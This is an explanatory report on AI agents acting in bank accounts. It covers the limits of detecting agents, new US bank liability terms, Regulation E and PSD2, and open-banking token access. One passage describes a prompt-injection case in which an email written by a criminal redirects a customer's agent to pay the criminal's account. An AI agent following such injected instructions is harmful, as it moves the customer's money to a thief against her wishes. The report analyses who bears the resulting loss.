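Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 logins and agents make 0.5% of them, or 5,000. A detector that catches 99% of agent logins and wrongly flags 1% of human logins would flag 4,950 of the 5,000 agent logins and 9,950 of the 995,000 human logins, so only about a third of its 14,900 flags would be correct. In general, the share of correct flags is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of logins made by agents, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. The table shows how this share changes.

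| Logins by agents | Agents detected | People wrongly flagged | Agents flagged | People flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 1% | 4,950 | 9,950 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 0.1% | 4,950 | 995 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 0.1% | 4,000 | 995 | 80% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 3.16% | 4,950 | 31,442 | 14% |
| 5% | 99% | 1% | 49,500 | 9,500 | 84% |

The second and third rows show that a detector can miss a fifth of the agents and its flags will still be nearly as reliable. A high false-positive rate, however, makes the flags unreliable. The perfect scores in both studies are compatible with a false-positive rate of 1%, and neither study tested enough people to establish a rate of 0.1%. A bank would need thousands of confirmed human logins to do that.

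*FP-Inconsistent* measured the 3.16% rate in the fourth row by sending a private link to students at the researchers' university and counting how many of the 2,206 resulting requests its rules wrongly flagged. The paper suggests that some students may have been experimenting with tools that change the user agent string. Bank customers probably do this less often, so a bank's rate might be lower. But the rules only looked for contradictions between technical traits, and a detector that also judged behaviour could make further mistakes.

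The last row shows what would happen if agents became ten times as common. Most flags would then be correct, even though the detector would be no better. Almost as many people would be flagged by mistake, and that number matters more to them than the percentage of flags that are correct.

If the bank locks out everyone the first detector flags, it turns away two people for every agent. At a bank with a million logins a day, almost 10,000 customers would lose access every day, and many would phone the bank. Some would be trying to pay rent or stop a fraudulent payment. A step-up check is much less disruptive for these customers, but an agent's owner can usually pass it on the agent's behalf. The bank can ask for another code based on a weak signal, but it needs a much better one to refuse entry.

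### People who browse like software

False positives aren't spread evenly across customers. Most people would probably never be flagged, and a few would be flagged repeatedly because they always browse in the same unusual way. If each login instead had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a customer who logged in 100 times a year would have a 63% chance of at least one.

Some customers resemble agents because they are being careful. A password manager fills in the username and password without any key presses, much as Claude for Chrome fills in a form. A customer who avoids typing errors by pasting a plumber's account number from his invoice enters it the way ChatGPT's agent does. The *FP-Inconsistent* rules flagged every request from Tor, a browser that hides the user's address, because the browser's clock did not match the location of the address.

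Many people with disabilities cannot use a mouse and rely on a keyboard or a device that stands in for one. *WebsiteBot Plug-in and Flagging Users with Accessibility Challenges* (catherine_kumseun, 2021), a post on an Adobe forum, asks whether a tool that treated visitors who didn't move the mouse as likely bots could misclassify such people, but does not show that it did. A missing pointer trail was also one of the strongest signals in Wang and colleagues' test. All the people in that test were undergraduates, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not cover the full range of human behaviour. Voice control and screen readers, which read a page aloud to blind users, can also produce clicks without a trail. Customers who rely on these tools may be the most likely to be mistaken for agents, though they are also among those with the most to gain from using one.

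A detector's overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 2% of a bank's logins come from people who use assistive software, and the detector wrongly flags half of those logins but only 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is about 1.1%, which sounds tolerable, and the bank would notice the problem only if it measured the rate for assistive-software users separately.

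The usual remedy is to challenge doubtful visitors with a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them. *FP-Inconsistent* recommends this, and suggests storing the result in a cookie so that the same person doesn't have to solve one every time. But CAPTCHAs may be the wrong choice for a bank. Screen-reader users surveyed in 2023 and 2024 ranked them as the most troublesome thing on the web, according to Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025). Screen readers cannot read out the distorted picture in a standard visual CAPTCHA, while some agents can solve CAPTCHAs or hand them to their users. A code sent by a method the customer already uses would be fairer, though it would not show whether an agent was at work.

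### Whose software it is

Even a perfect detector would show only that software was operating the account. Suppose that a million logins include 5,000 by agents, and that thieves are behind 50 of those. The detector would pick out all 5,000, but the fingerprints might not show which 50 are the thieves', since thieves can use the same commercial agents as honest customers.

Many banks already have behavioural biometrics tools to check whether a visitor is the customer. These compare the way the visitor types, moves the mouse or holds a phone with a profile of that customer's usual habits. Banks and other financial firms account for almost 44% of the market for this technology, according to estimates in Biometric Update's *Beyond the password*. People's habits are distinctive enough for this. Kang and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 150,000 people over two years, which found that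 browsing behaviour is highly individual and changes only slowly, over months.

A behavioural profile works well against a thief who types the stolen password himself, because he types differently from the customer. Transmit Security's *Blinded by the Agent* (2025) warns that behavioural biometrics breaks down when people hand tasks to agents, since even a legitimate agent's actions look nothing like a person's. Transmit Security sells fraud-prevention software and has an interest in banks replacing their current systems, but the argument is sound. The customer's agent and the thief both fail to match her profile. If the bank updated the profile to include the agent, a thief using the same agent would match it too.

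The device adds some information. Besides recognising a familiar laptop, a bank can check whether it has run an agent before and whether it has been involved in fraud elsewhere, two questions that a supplier to banks recommends in BioCatch's *Is that your customer their agent or someone or something else*. Combined with behaviour, they separate some cases:

| What is happening | Device | Behaviour |
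|---|---|---|
| The customer banks by herself | Known | Hers |
| Her agent works in her browser | Known | An agent's |
| Her agent works in a remote browser | Unknown or shared | An agent's |
| A thief types the stolen password | Usually unknown | A stranger's |
| A thief uses a remote agent | Unknown or shared | An agent's |

The second row helps the bank most, because a known laptop makes it more likely that the customer started the agent. Malware on her laptop could produce the same pattern, though. The third and fifth rows are identical. The history of a remote browser doesn't help much either, because many people may use machines that look the same. If a thief has used one, the bank may suspect every honest customer who uses that agent.

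BioCatch accepts that one signal may not be enough to recognise malicious intent, and argues that many signals over a whole session are more likely to reveal it. That is plausible for crude theft, where the agent adds a new payee and empties the account. But an honest customer can ask her agent to do the same, for example to pay the deposit on a house, and the way the agent clicks would not show whose instructions it was following. Signed requests, which prove cryptographically which organisation's software sent them, would supply part of the missing evidence.

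Better detection also reduces every customer's privacy, because the bank has to record the devices and movements of all its customers to find the half per cent of logins that come from agents. *SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on web tracking, reports that 80% of browser fingerprints change within ten days, so a bank that relies on them has to keep collecting. Behaviour lasts longer, since a customer can't easily change the way she types as she could a leaked password. It can also identify her. The review estimates that a person's touch gestures on a phone carry roughly 20 bits of information, which in principle is enough to single out one person in about a million.

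Some traits reveal personal information that the bank doesn't want. Browser extensions can indicate a person's health or religion, and a website can detect that a visitor uses a screen reader, according to *Broken Access* (2026). If a bank exempted screen-reader users from its behavioural checks, it would be keeping a record of which customers are probably blind.

Vekaria and colleagues point out that firms use the same fingerprinting techniques to catch fraud and to track people across the web, and that researchers have only begun to find ways for outsiders to tell which purpose a firm has. For now, customers have to trust that their bank collects this data only to protect their accounts.

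## Account terms and who pays for an agent's mistakes

A bank that cannot reliably tell an agent from its customer can still decide in advance who bears the loss when the agent makes a mistake. In October and November 2026, several large US banks used their account terms to put that loss on the customer. Payment law limits this by giving consumers some protections that a contract cannot remove.

### From shared passwords to AI agents

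Banks have long told customers to keep their passwords secret and have held them responsible if they let someone else into the account. One Citibank credit-card agreement makes the cardholder pay for transactions by anyone she lets use the account, even if she didn't intend to be responsible for them.

Some banks also let customers share account access, provided the other person has his own login. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), effective 21 May, lets an account owner appoint a delegate, such as a bookkeeper, and limit what he can do. Everything the delegate does counts as authorised by the owner, including transactions she "did not want or intend", until she tells the bank that his authority has ended and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act.

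Wells Fargo's wording on AI agents, added in November, applies much the same rule to software. But a delegate has his own username, which lets the bank see when he is acting and remove him without disturbing the owner. The bank can't do either when an agent uses the owner's password.

The May agreement might not have covered agents. It tied responsibility to an "authorized representative", defined as a person with actual or apparent authority, and software isn't obviously a person. Wells Fargo presents the new terms as a clarification, but they also settle this doubt in the bank's favour.

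### The new terms at six banks

Wells Fargo tells customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that it "may" treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer. Customers who keep using online banking after 24 November accept the change without signing anything.

The contract is firmer than the summary. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a new Section 15, under which Wells Fargo treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank does not review what agents do, even when someone has manipulated an agent's inputs, and it can require customers to register their agents. Its definition of an agent includes software with no autonomy, so it could cover a script that a small business runs every Friday to pay its bills.

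Citi went further in the week of 16 November with a new Section H, which also defines agents broadly (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*). If a customer gives an agent her login details, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised. If the details then leak to another person or agent, Citi treats what that person or agent does as authorised too. The bank accepts no duty to check whether the agent's actions match the customer's instructions. It may also share her information with the agent, including sensitive personal information, and its privacy policy does not cover what the agent does with that information.

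JPMorgan Chase changed its terms on 27 October. They forbid third parties to log in with a customer's credentials, and a customer who gives an outside AI access anyway takes on all the risks and losses, according to *Bankerna*, a Swedish comparison of the banks (Colliander, 2026). Bank of America warned against sharing passwords the same day. The table shows the six banks' positions, without the exceptions that the law requires.

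| Bank | What it changed | What the customer answers for |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Terms, 27 October | All losses from letting in an outside agent, which the terms forbid |
| Bank of America | Warning, 27 October | What an agent does with her login |
| Citi | Terms, week of 16 November | Everything the agent does, and what others do with login details that leak |
| PNC | Terms, 18 November | What an agent does with the access she gave it |
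| Citizens | Email to customers, week of 16 November | Everything an AI assistant does |
| Wells Fargo | Terms, 24 November | Everything the agent does until the bank hears that she has ended its access |

Several of these banks also claim a right to keep agents out. Citi may disconnect an outside agent at any time without notice, and Wells Fargo reserves the right to restrict or block certain tools. PNC has restricted unauthorised payments and transfers by AI, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). So Citi and Wells Fargo can act against an agent whenever they choose, but promise nothing if they fail to. These claims don't settle whether the law lets a bank block an agent that the customer wants.

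Only Wells Fargo appears to link a customer's liability to proof that she has ended her agent's access. She must revoke the agent's authority in time, keep evidence of this, and show it to the bank on request. She stays responsible until the bank has been told. A spokesperson told American Banker, Colliander reports, that customers can grant and revoke an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when they do.

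A customer may find it hard to prove that she told an agent to stop. The operator might email her a confirmation when she disconnects her account, but if she removes a browser extension, she may have no record of doing so. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked American Banker what happens if a customer can prove that she told the agent to stop and it carries on. Under Wells Fargo's terms, she would still be responsible until she told the bank.

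### Regulation E

Wells Fargo, JPMorgan and Citi all limit their clauses to what the law allows. For US consumers, the main law is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, along with its implementing rules, Regulation E. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for most of these rules. They cover most electronic payments from personal accounts, but generally not wire transfers or business accounts, so a plumber whose agent runs his firm's account can't rely on them.

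Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. The transfer does not count as unauthorised, however, if the customer "furnished" the access device to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. An access device can be a card, a code or another means of getting into the account, so a username and password count.

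The CFPB's official commentary applies this exception to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed. If a customer lends her brother her card and code to withdraw $100 and he takes $900, she cannot recover the other $800 from the bank. A legal alert on Mondaq extends the reasoning to AI agents. On this reading, the law presumes a transfer is authorised once a customer has given an agent her credentials to make payments, even if the agent does something she didn't intend.

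#### What the customer can lose

If a transfer is unauthorised, the customer's share of the loss depends mainly on how quickly she reports it. If she tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has lost or stolen her access device, she loses at most $50. If she takes longer, the limit is

L = min($500, min($50, A) + B)

where A is what the thief took by the end of those two business days, and B is what he took after that and before she reported it. The bank must show that an earlier report would have prevented B.

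Suppose a thief takes $300 in the first two days and another $200 before the customer reports the theft on the ninth day. She loses $50 of the first amount and all of the second, a total of $250. If the second amount is $1,200 instead of $200, the formula gives $1,250, but her loss is capped at $500. Bank statements have a separate deadline. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she can lose any money taken after that deadline that a timely report would have saved.

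A customer's carelessness does not raise the limits on her liability. According to the commentary, even a customer who writes her PIN on her card keeps the same protection. In court, the bank must prove that the transfer was authorised.

Banks cannot use the new account terms to make customers give up these rights, because under the Act no agreement between a consumer and anyone else may waive a right it confers. In its 2021 published answers on Regulation E, the CFPB concluded that a bank cannot rely on a term that removes the liability limits when a consumer has shared her account information with a third party. It added that a customer may still have given someone real authority under the regulation. A clause therefore cannot make an unauthorised transfer authorised, but much of what an agent does may count as authorised anyway.

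#### Whether software is a person

The exception applies to transfers by a "person" to whom the customer gave access. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. Colliander notes that courts and regulators have not yet decided whether an agent counts as an authorised intermediary of this kind.

Even if the exception doesn't apply to a customer's agent, the transfer isn't necessarily unauthorised, because the basic definition also requires that a person other than the customer initiated it. If no other person was involved, the transfer is hers, just as it would be if her browser had sent it. To get a refund, she has to identify somebody else who initiated the transfer.

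That could be the company that runs the agent, but if the customer gave the company her password, the exception probably applies to it. It could also be a criminal who hijacked the agent. In that case she has a much better argument, because she never gave him anything.

Older US law on electronic contracts supports treating an agent as the customer's tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that almost every state has adopted, covers programs that act without a human reviewing each step. Under its official comments, the person who uses such a program is responsible for the results. But the drafters foresaw that programs might become autonomous, and suggested that courts could then interpret the act's definition of these programs differently. The act is about making contracts, not moving money from bank accounts, so a court could borrow its reasoning but wouldn't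 have to.

Whether a customer has furnished access also depends on how the agent got in. A customer who stores her password with an operator has furnished it in the ordinary sense. If she types it into a remote browser that the model cannot read, she has arguably furnished it to the company that runs the browser. If she logs in on her own laptop and lets an extension use the open session, she has not given anyone her password. A bank could reply that an open session is itself a means of access. Regulators wrote the rule for cards and codes, and a court could go either way.

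#### Notice to the bank

The exception ends when the customer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. Regulation E doesn't require her to prove that she also told the person. Under its liability limits, she can notify the bank in person, by phone or in writing, and she only has to take reasonable steps to get the information to the bank.

A call to Wells Fargo should therefore protect a consumer from then on, even if she has no screenshot showing that she disconnected the agent. The bank may still ask for one, but refusing a refund only because she had none would probably conflict with the bar on waivers. The evidence matters more if she told only the operator, since under Regulation E she remains responsible until she tells the bank.

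Wells Fargo's May agreement also gave the bank a reasonable opportunity to act after an account owner reports that a delegate's authority has ended, unless the law provides otherwise. The exception in Regulation E doesn't include this delay. The difference could matter with an agent that works overnight, because the bank may be unable to stop it until the customer changes her password.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

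The EU's rules are in the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015, and the UK kept nearly the same ones in its Payment Services Regulations 2017. Under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank, whereas under Regulation E the main question is who initiated the transfer.

A bank might write into its contract that a customer consents to any payment made after a login with her credentials. But the bank must still prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly, and a record that her credentials were used is not necessarily enough to show that she authorised it. Banks cannot contract out of these rules with consumers.

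The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. The customer may have to bear the first €50, or £35 in the UK, if a thief used stolen credentials. If the bank didn't ask for the strong customer authentication that the law requires, the customer normally pays nothing unless she acted fraudulently.

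A careless customer has weaker protection in Europe than in the US. In Europe, she must take all reasonable steps to keep her credentials safe, and she bears the whole loss if the bank proves that she failed to do so intentionally or through gross negligence. Under the recitals to PSD2, gross negligence means a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a security code next to the card where anyone could find it.

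A customer who gives an agent her password does so on purpose, which could look worse than carelessness, but she may have chosen a large company that stores passwords securely. PSD2 also lets licensed payment firms use a customer's credentials in certain circumstances, so sharing them isn't always a breach. This doesn't cover unlicensed operators, but a customer may not know whether an operator has a licence. A bank would have a stronger case against her if it had warned her clearly.

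Under UK law, the bank can also rely on apparent authority. If a customer leads the bank to believe that someone may act for her, she may have to accept what that person does, even if it goes beyond what she privately allowed. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints about financial firms, has often reasoned this way about customers who gave relatives their card and PIN. An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, because it can't be a party to anything, but the ombudsman could still ask what the bank was entitled to assume from a correct login.

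A bank that can detect AI agents may have to do more to protect customers from them. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court explained that a bank must not carry out an instruction from a customer's agent if the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that the agent is defrauding the customer. The judges had human agents in mind, such as company directors. If courts extended the principle to software, a bank that had detected an agent and seen it empty an account could find it harder to claim ignorance than a bank with no detector.

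### Three losses under both systems

A customer asks her agent to pay a plumber's bill of 240 dollars, euros or pounds. The table shows how the loss would likely fall between her and the bank if the agent pays too much, follows instructions in text written by a criminal, or loses her password to a thief. She may have a separate claim against the agent's operator or whoever received the money.

| What happens | United States | EU and UK |
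|---|---|---|
| The agent pays 2,400 instead of 240 | The customer bears it. Largely settled | The customer probably bears it. Partly contested |
| Injected text sends the payment to a criminal | Contested | Contested |
| The operator leaks the password and a thief uses it | The bank bears nearly all of it. Largely settled, though Citi's terms point the other way | The bank bears nearly all of it unless the customer was grossly negligent, which is contested |

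#### Paying 2,400 instead of 240

The agent overpaid the plumber by 2,160, but nobody stole anything. In the US, the customer is responsible for the payment however a court classifies the agent. If the operator is a person to whom she furnished access, she is responsible even though it exceeded its authority, until she tells the bank that it is no longer authorized. If the agent is merely her tool, she made the payment herself. Regulation E also requires banks to correct their own errors, but here the bank followed the instruction it received.

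In Europe, she can argue that she consented only to a payment of 240. That argument is weak if the bank showed her the amount and asked her to approve the payment, because she then approved 2,400. Without an approval step, the bank would have to rely on its terms or on apparent authority. The rules on badly executed payments don't help her, because they make banks responsible for departing from a payment order, and this order was for 2,400.

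Her best remedy in both places is to ask the plumber for the money back. The law generally requires someone who receives a mistaken payment to return it. She also knows his name and address, and he has a business to protect, which is rarely true of a criminal.

#### Text that diverts the payment

Now suppose the agent finds an email written to redirect it with false payment details, and sends the 240 to a criminal's account. The bank would say that the customer gave the agent access and is responsible when the agent misuses it. Wells Fargo's terms appear to be written for this case, since they cover manipulated inputs.

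The customer could reasonably reply that writing to her agent was no different from putting malware on her laptop. If the criminal had used malware to send the money, he would have initiated the transfer without her authority, and she could probably get it back. The commentary on Regulation E already treats a transfer as unauthorised when someone obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud. That is harder to apply here, because the criminal never had the password and instead persuaded software that had it to act for him.

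A bank could compare a hijacked agent's transfer with one that a criminal tricks a customer into making herself. Regulation E generally doesn't protect her in that case, because she initiated the transfer. The question is whether the hijacked agent is more like malware, which takes control away from the customer, or like a customer who believed a lie. It resembles both, because it acts without her knowledge, as malware does, but is software that she chose and instructed.

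In Europe, the customer starts from a somewhat better position, because she never consented to pay the criminal and the bank has to prove that she did. But if the agent filled in the wrong account number and she then approved the payment on her phone, a bank would say that she consented to it.

UK customers may have another way to recover their money. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many consumers whom a criminal deceives or manipulates into sending money through the UK's Faster Payments system, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. If the criminal deceived only the customer's agent, the bank could argue that the rules don't apply because the customer herself wasn't deceived. Her claim would fit the rules better if she approved the payment because the agent showed her false details.

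#### A password leaked by the operator

Suppose a thief breaks into the operator's systems, gets the customer's password and takes $3,000 from her account in one day. She learns of the break-in on Monday and calls her bank on Tuesday. Under Regulation E she should lose $50 and the bank $2,950. If she waited until the following week, she would still lose only $50, provided the thief took nothing more, because her delay would have cost the bank nothing. The two-day period starts when she learns of the theft, so an operator's failure to tell her about a break-in shouldn't increase her loss.

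The furnished-access exception doesn't fit here, because she gave her password to the operator and the thief stole it. The CFPB's published answers similarly treat a transfer as unauthorised if a hacker obtains a consumer's account information from a third party and uses it to make the transfer. Citi's clause, read literally, would leave her with the whole $3,000 loss. 송 relays the view of the outlet Startup Fortune that defining the use of a stolen password as the customer's instruction is a sizeable claim for a contract to make. Citi's exception for applicable law probably keeps the clause from directly conflicting with the Act, but it would also make this part of the clause largely ineffective for consumers.

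The case would be harder if an employee of the operator misused the password. The customer furnished the password to the company, and the bank could argue that the employee was part of the company. The customer could answer that the employee was stealing from the company as well as from her.

In Europe, the bank would normally refund everything except the first €50 (£35 in the UK), then try to show that the customer was grossly negligent in storing her password with the operator. The result might depend on what the bank had told her and how the operator had described its security. If the thief also got past strong customer authentication, the bank's case would be easier to make against a customer who had let the agent read her security codes.

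### Who should bear the loss

The banks' case is strongest for honest mistakes. A bank never sees what the customer asked her agent to do. It didn't choose the agent, can't inspect it, and may not know the customer has switched it off. If banks had to refund every payment an agent got wrong, they would be insuring software that other companies design, and customers would have less reason to choose an agent carefully. Citi's spokesperson told reporters that the bank wants customers to understand the risks of sharing their credentials.

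The Korea Daily reports that Bill Demchak, PNC's chief executive, thinks AI companies should be directly responsible for payment accidents and complains that they handle people's money like children with a new toy. His view has some logic, because an operator can make its agent harder to fool and keep passwords safer, which neither the bank nor the customer can do.

But operators have contracts too, and OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 limited its liability to $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever was greater. Regulation E can make a company other than the bank responsible for unauthorised transfers, but mainly if it issues the consumer its own access device and has no agreement with the bank about it. An operator that only types in the customer's bank password has not issued an access device. Demchak's proposal would therefore probably need a new rule, or contracts in which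 banks admit agents on condition that their operators pay for certain losses.

Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, told Wired that consumers approve goals, not each click, as Colliander reports. Wells Fargo's terms make customers solely responsible for monitoring their agents, but having to monitor an agent would remove much of the point of having one. Civic Shout's *Tell Big Banks*, a petition to five large US banks, asks them to require explicit approval before an agent moves money, let customers revoke access immediately, and promptly investigate unauthorised payments. It does not specify who should ultimately bear the loss.

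Customers could also argue that a bank can spread losses better than a household can, and that a bank will work harder to prevent losses if it has to pay for some of them. The second argument is stronger for theft than for a payment of the wrong amount, because a bank can notice a new payee and ask for approval, but it can't know that the plumber's bill was 240.

Banks also have commercial reasons to discourage outside agents, which can move customers' cheap deposits to accounts that pay more. Colliander cites TechCrunch's observation that Citi's new terms don't cover the bank's own AI agents. A bank has more control over its own agent, so it is fair to treat it differently, but a customer who fears losing her savings will have a reason to choose the bank's agent even if another is better. If an account owner gives someone else access, Wells Fargo holds the owner responsible for what that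 person does through the bank's own AI tools, so using a bank's agent doesn't always remove the risk.

The terms may discourage customers from telling the bank about an agent. A customer who loses money to a thief and admits that she once gave an agent her password gives the bank an argument for refusing a refund. If she says nothing about the agent, the bank loses information it needs to recognise attacks. A clause promising a refund to customers who report quickly and say which agent they used would encourage them to tell the bank.

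### Regulators, courts and legislators

No court or regulator had tested the clauses by 23 November, according to Colliander. 송 reports that no US government agency had taken a public position on them either. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) said that regulators were reportedly examining banks' liability policies on AI agents to see whether the banks were being unfair, though this may lead to nothing.

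Under US consumer finance law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. A bank would argue that customers can avoid the risk by keeping their passwords to themselves. But a customer who has read in her account terms that every action counts as authorised may not know that the law still protects her after a theft, and may never ask for her money back. Adding "subject to applicable law" makes such a clause easier to defend in court, but does little to help customers who don't know what the law says.

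Financial services attorneys told Law360 that agents could test the limits of existing consumer protection law and lead to litigation (*AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*). The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, had already begun to examine the law. *Agentic AI Payments*, a paper from its autumn 2025 symposium, has a chapter on what existing law covers and where it leaves gaps.

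Precedents may come slowly, because many disputes will never be public. Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge, and bars customers from joining class actions. A customer who has lost a few hundred dollars is unlikely to hire a lawyer, and an arbitrator's decision in her case wouldn't bind anyone else. A public authority could avoid this obstacle by bringing its own case.

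Congress could settle the matter by amending the Act. In 2024, Democrats introduced the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, which would have extended the Act's protection to consumers whom a criminal deceives into making a payment, but it did not pass. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a Payment Services Regulation that requires banks to refund some customers whom a criminal deceives by posing as their bank. Both measures cover deceived people, so lawmakers would still have to decide what happens when a criminal deceives only the software. The CFPB could partly settle the matter without new legislation by adding AI agents to its commentary alongside the family member and co-worker, and by saying whether a hijacked agent still acts for the customer.

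## From screen scraping to open-banking interfaces

For about two decades, budgeting apps and lenders collected account data by logging in with customers' passwords. Much of that traffic has since moved to interfaces where the app never sees a password. This is the closest precedent for AI agents, but it mostly concerns reading accounts, and an agent that pays a bill has to move money.

### Logging in as the customer

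Suppose the customer wants one app to show her accounts at three banks. With screen scraping, she types her username and password for each bank into the app. Carpenter (2021), in *Testimony of Tom Carpenter*, told a US House task force that most apps don't keep these details but pass them to an aggregator, a firm that connects many apps to many banks and passes account data between them. The aggregator's program logs in to each bank's website with her credentials and copies the balances and transactions from pages meant for her. Somebody has to store her password because the program must log in again whenever the app needs fresh data.

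Apps relied on this method because it did not require a bank's permission. The US had more than 14,000 financial institutions when Carpenter testified, and a scraper could in principle read accounts at any of them that had a website. Customers could see all their money in one place, and lenders could use cash flow to judge applicants with little credit history. By 2024, more than 100 million Americans had used outside firms to reach their account data, according to an estimate in the CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025).

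Banks objected to screen scraping for reasons they now repeat about agents. A company they hadn't chosen held their customers' passwords, and automated logins added load to their servers. The access was also far wider than most apps needed. An app that needed only a customer's payday could also see her payments to a clinic, and the CFPB says transactions can reveal medical conditions and substance abuse. Banks had a commercial motive too, since some of the apps competed with them.

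In November 2015, several of the largest US banks, including JPMorgan Chase, restricted aggregators' access, and some customers' budgeting apps stopped updating. In January 2017, JPMorgan agreed to supply data through an interface to Intuit, which then owned the budgeting app Mint. Scraping also led to a class action against Plaid, one of the largest aggregators, which it later paid $58 million to settle. The suit accused Plaid, among other things, of showing customers login screens that imitated their banks' own. Plaid denied wrongdoing.

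### Replacing the password with a token

Open banking lets customers share account data or start payments without sharing their passwords. The bank offers an API, an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another in a fixed format. Before an app can connect to customers' accounts, the app or its aggregator registers with the bank and receives an identifier and a way to prove its identity, such as a secret key.

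When the customer asks the app to connect her account, the app sends her browser to the bank's website. The request contains the app's identifier, the types of data to be shared and a web address to return her to afterwards. She logs in on the bank's site as usual, and the bank can ask for a second factor, but the app sees none of this. The bank then tells her which company is requesting access and lets her choose which accounts to share.

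If she agrees, the bank sends her browser back to the app with a short code. Other software on her laptop might copy the code as it passes through the browser, so the code alone is not enough to get any data. The app's server has to send it directly to the bank, with proof of the app's identity, before it expires, usually within minutes. The bank then issues an access token with a scope, which lists what the token allows, and an expiry time, often less than an hour away. The bank can also issue a longer-lived token that the app exchanges for new access tokens, so the customer doesn't have to log in again each time one expires.

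The app attaches the access token to every request. If it asks for last month's transactions on the current account, the bank checks that the token is valid and covers that account, then returns the data. If it asks about a savings account that the customer didn't select, the bank refuses. When she wants to stop sharing, she tells the bank, which cancels the app's tokens. Her password stays the same and her other apps keep working.

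A valid token therefore shows the bank which company is making the request, which customer gave it permission and what that permission covers. A password shows none of these reliably. The token does not show whether a person or a language model inside the company decided to make the request, or whether the customer would have wanted it.

A bank may give customers less choice than the technology permits. Under Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions*, a customer proves her identity, accepts the terms and confirms her preferences for selected accounts. But the terms define the shared data as almost anything her username and password would show her, now or in the future, including her date of birth and income. Sharing has no end date, so she has to tell the bank if she stops using the app. The bank accepts no responsibility for a break-in at the outside company. Her password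 is safer than with scraping, but an app she has forgotten about may keep receiving her data for years.

The table compares the two methods as they usually work.

| | Screen scraping | Token and API |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The aggregator holds the customer's password | Only the bank receives her password |
| Scope | Everything her login opens, including payments | The accounts and actions she agreed to, often only reading |
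| Revocation | She changes her password, which cuts off every app that uses it | She cancels one company's access |
| Audit trail | The bank's records show logins that look like hers | The bank's records show which company asked for what, and when |
| Breakage | The connection fails when the bank redesigns a page or asks for a code | The connection survives a redesign but fails if the API does |
| Cost | The aggregator maintains a program for each bank, and the bank handles the extra logins | The bank builds and runs an interface |

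The cost of the API explains much of the later quarrel between banks and apps. Building an API to a common standard, testing it with many companies and moving customers over can take years and cost millions of dollars, according to the Financial Data Exchange (FDX, 2025). FDX, the industry body for which Carpenter testified, writes the standard that most North American connections now follow.

### Europe's licensed firms

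In the EU, PSD2 gives customers a legal right to use two kinds of outside firm with any payment account they can reach online. An account-information firm collects data from a customer's accounts and presents it to her. A payment-initiation firm tells her bank to make a payment on her behalf. The bank must give both the access the law requires, without insisting on a contract or charging for it.

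In return, the firms need approval from a national regulator. Account-information firms only have to register, while payment-initiation firms need full authorisation and at least €50,000 in capital. Both must have insurance or a similar guarantee, and neither may use the customer's data for anything but the service she asked for.

A bank can identify a firm it has never dealt with by checking the firm's qualified certificate, a digital document from an approved issuer that names the firm, its regulator, its licence number and the services it may provide. One type of certificate secures the connection and identifies the firm to the bank. Another lets the firm seal each message, which gives the bank evidence of who sent it and that nobody changed it. The certificates identify companies, so they would not distinguish one customer's agent from another's. Newer schemes for signing agents' requests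 are meant to fill this gap.

#### The dispute over scraping

PSD2 left the technical rules to the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank regulators. The EBA's draft of February 2017 would have stopped outside firms from using the customer's own web pages once a bank offered a dedicated interface. The firms protested that a bank might deliberately or carelessly offer a bad interface, leaving them no other way to reach the customer's account. Banks answered that if firms could still use the web pages, banks would be paying for a new interface while the risks of the old method continued.

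The European Commission partly sided with the firms and proposed a fallback. The EBA objected in June 2017 that the fallback would raise costs and slow the development of common interfaces, but the Commission kept it in the final rules, which took effect in September 2019.

Under these rules, a bank can build a dedicated interface or let outside firms use the same pages as customers. A dedicated interface must work as well as those pages. If it leaves five requests in a row unanswered for 30 seconds each, it is presumed to have failed, and firms can use the customer pages until it recovers. A bank does not have to provide this fallback if its regulator is satisfied that the interface is good enough and that firms have used it widely for at least three months.

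Under European law, a firm using the fallback can still run software on pages designed for people, but it has to identify itself to the bank instead of posing as the customer. An outside agent that logs in with a customer's password without identifying itself does what the EU stopped licensed firms from doing in 2019.

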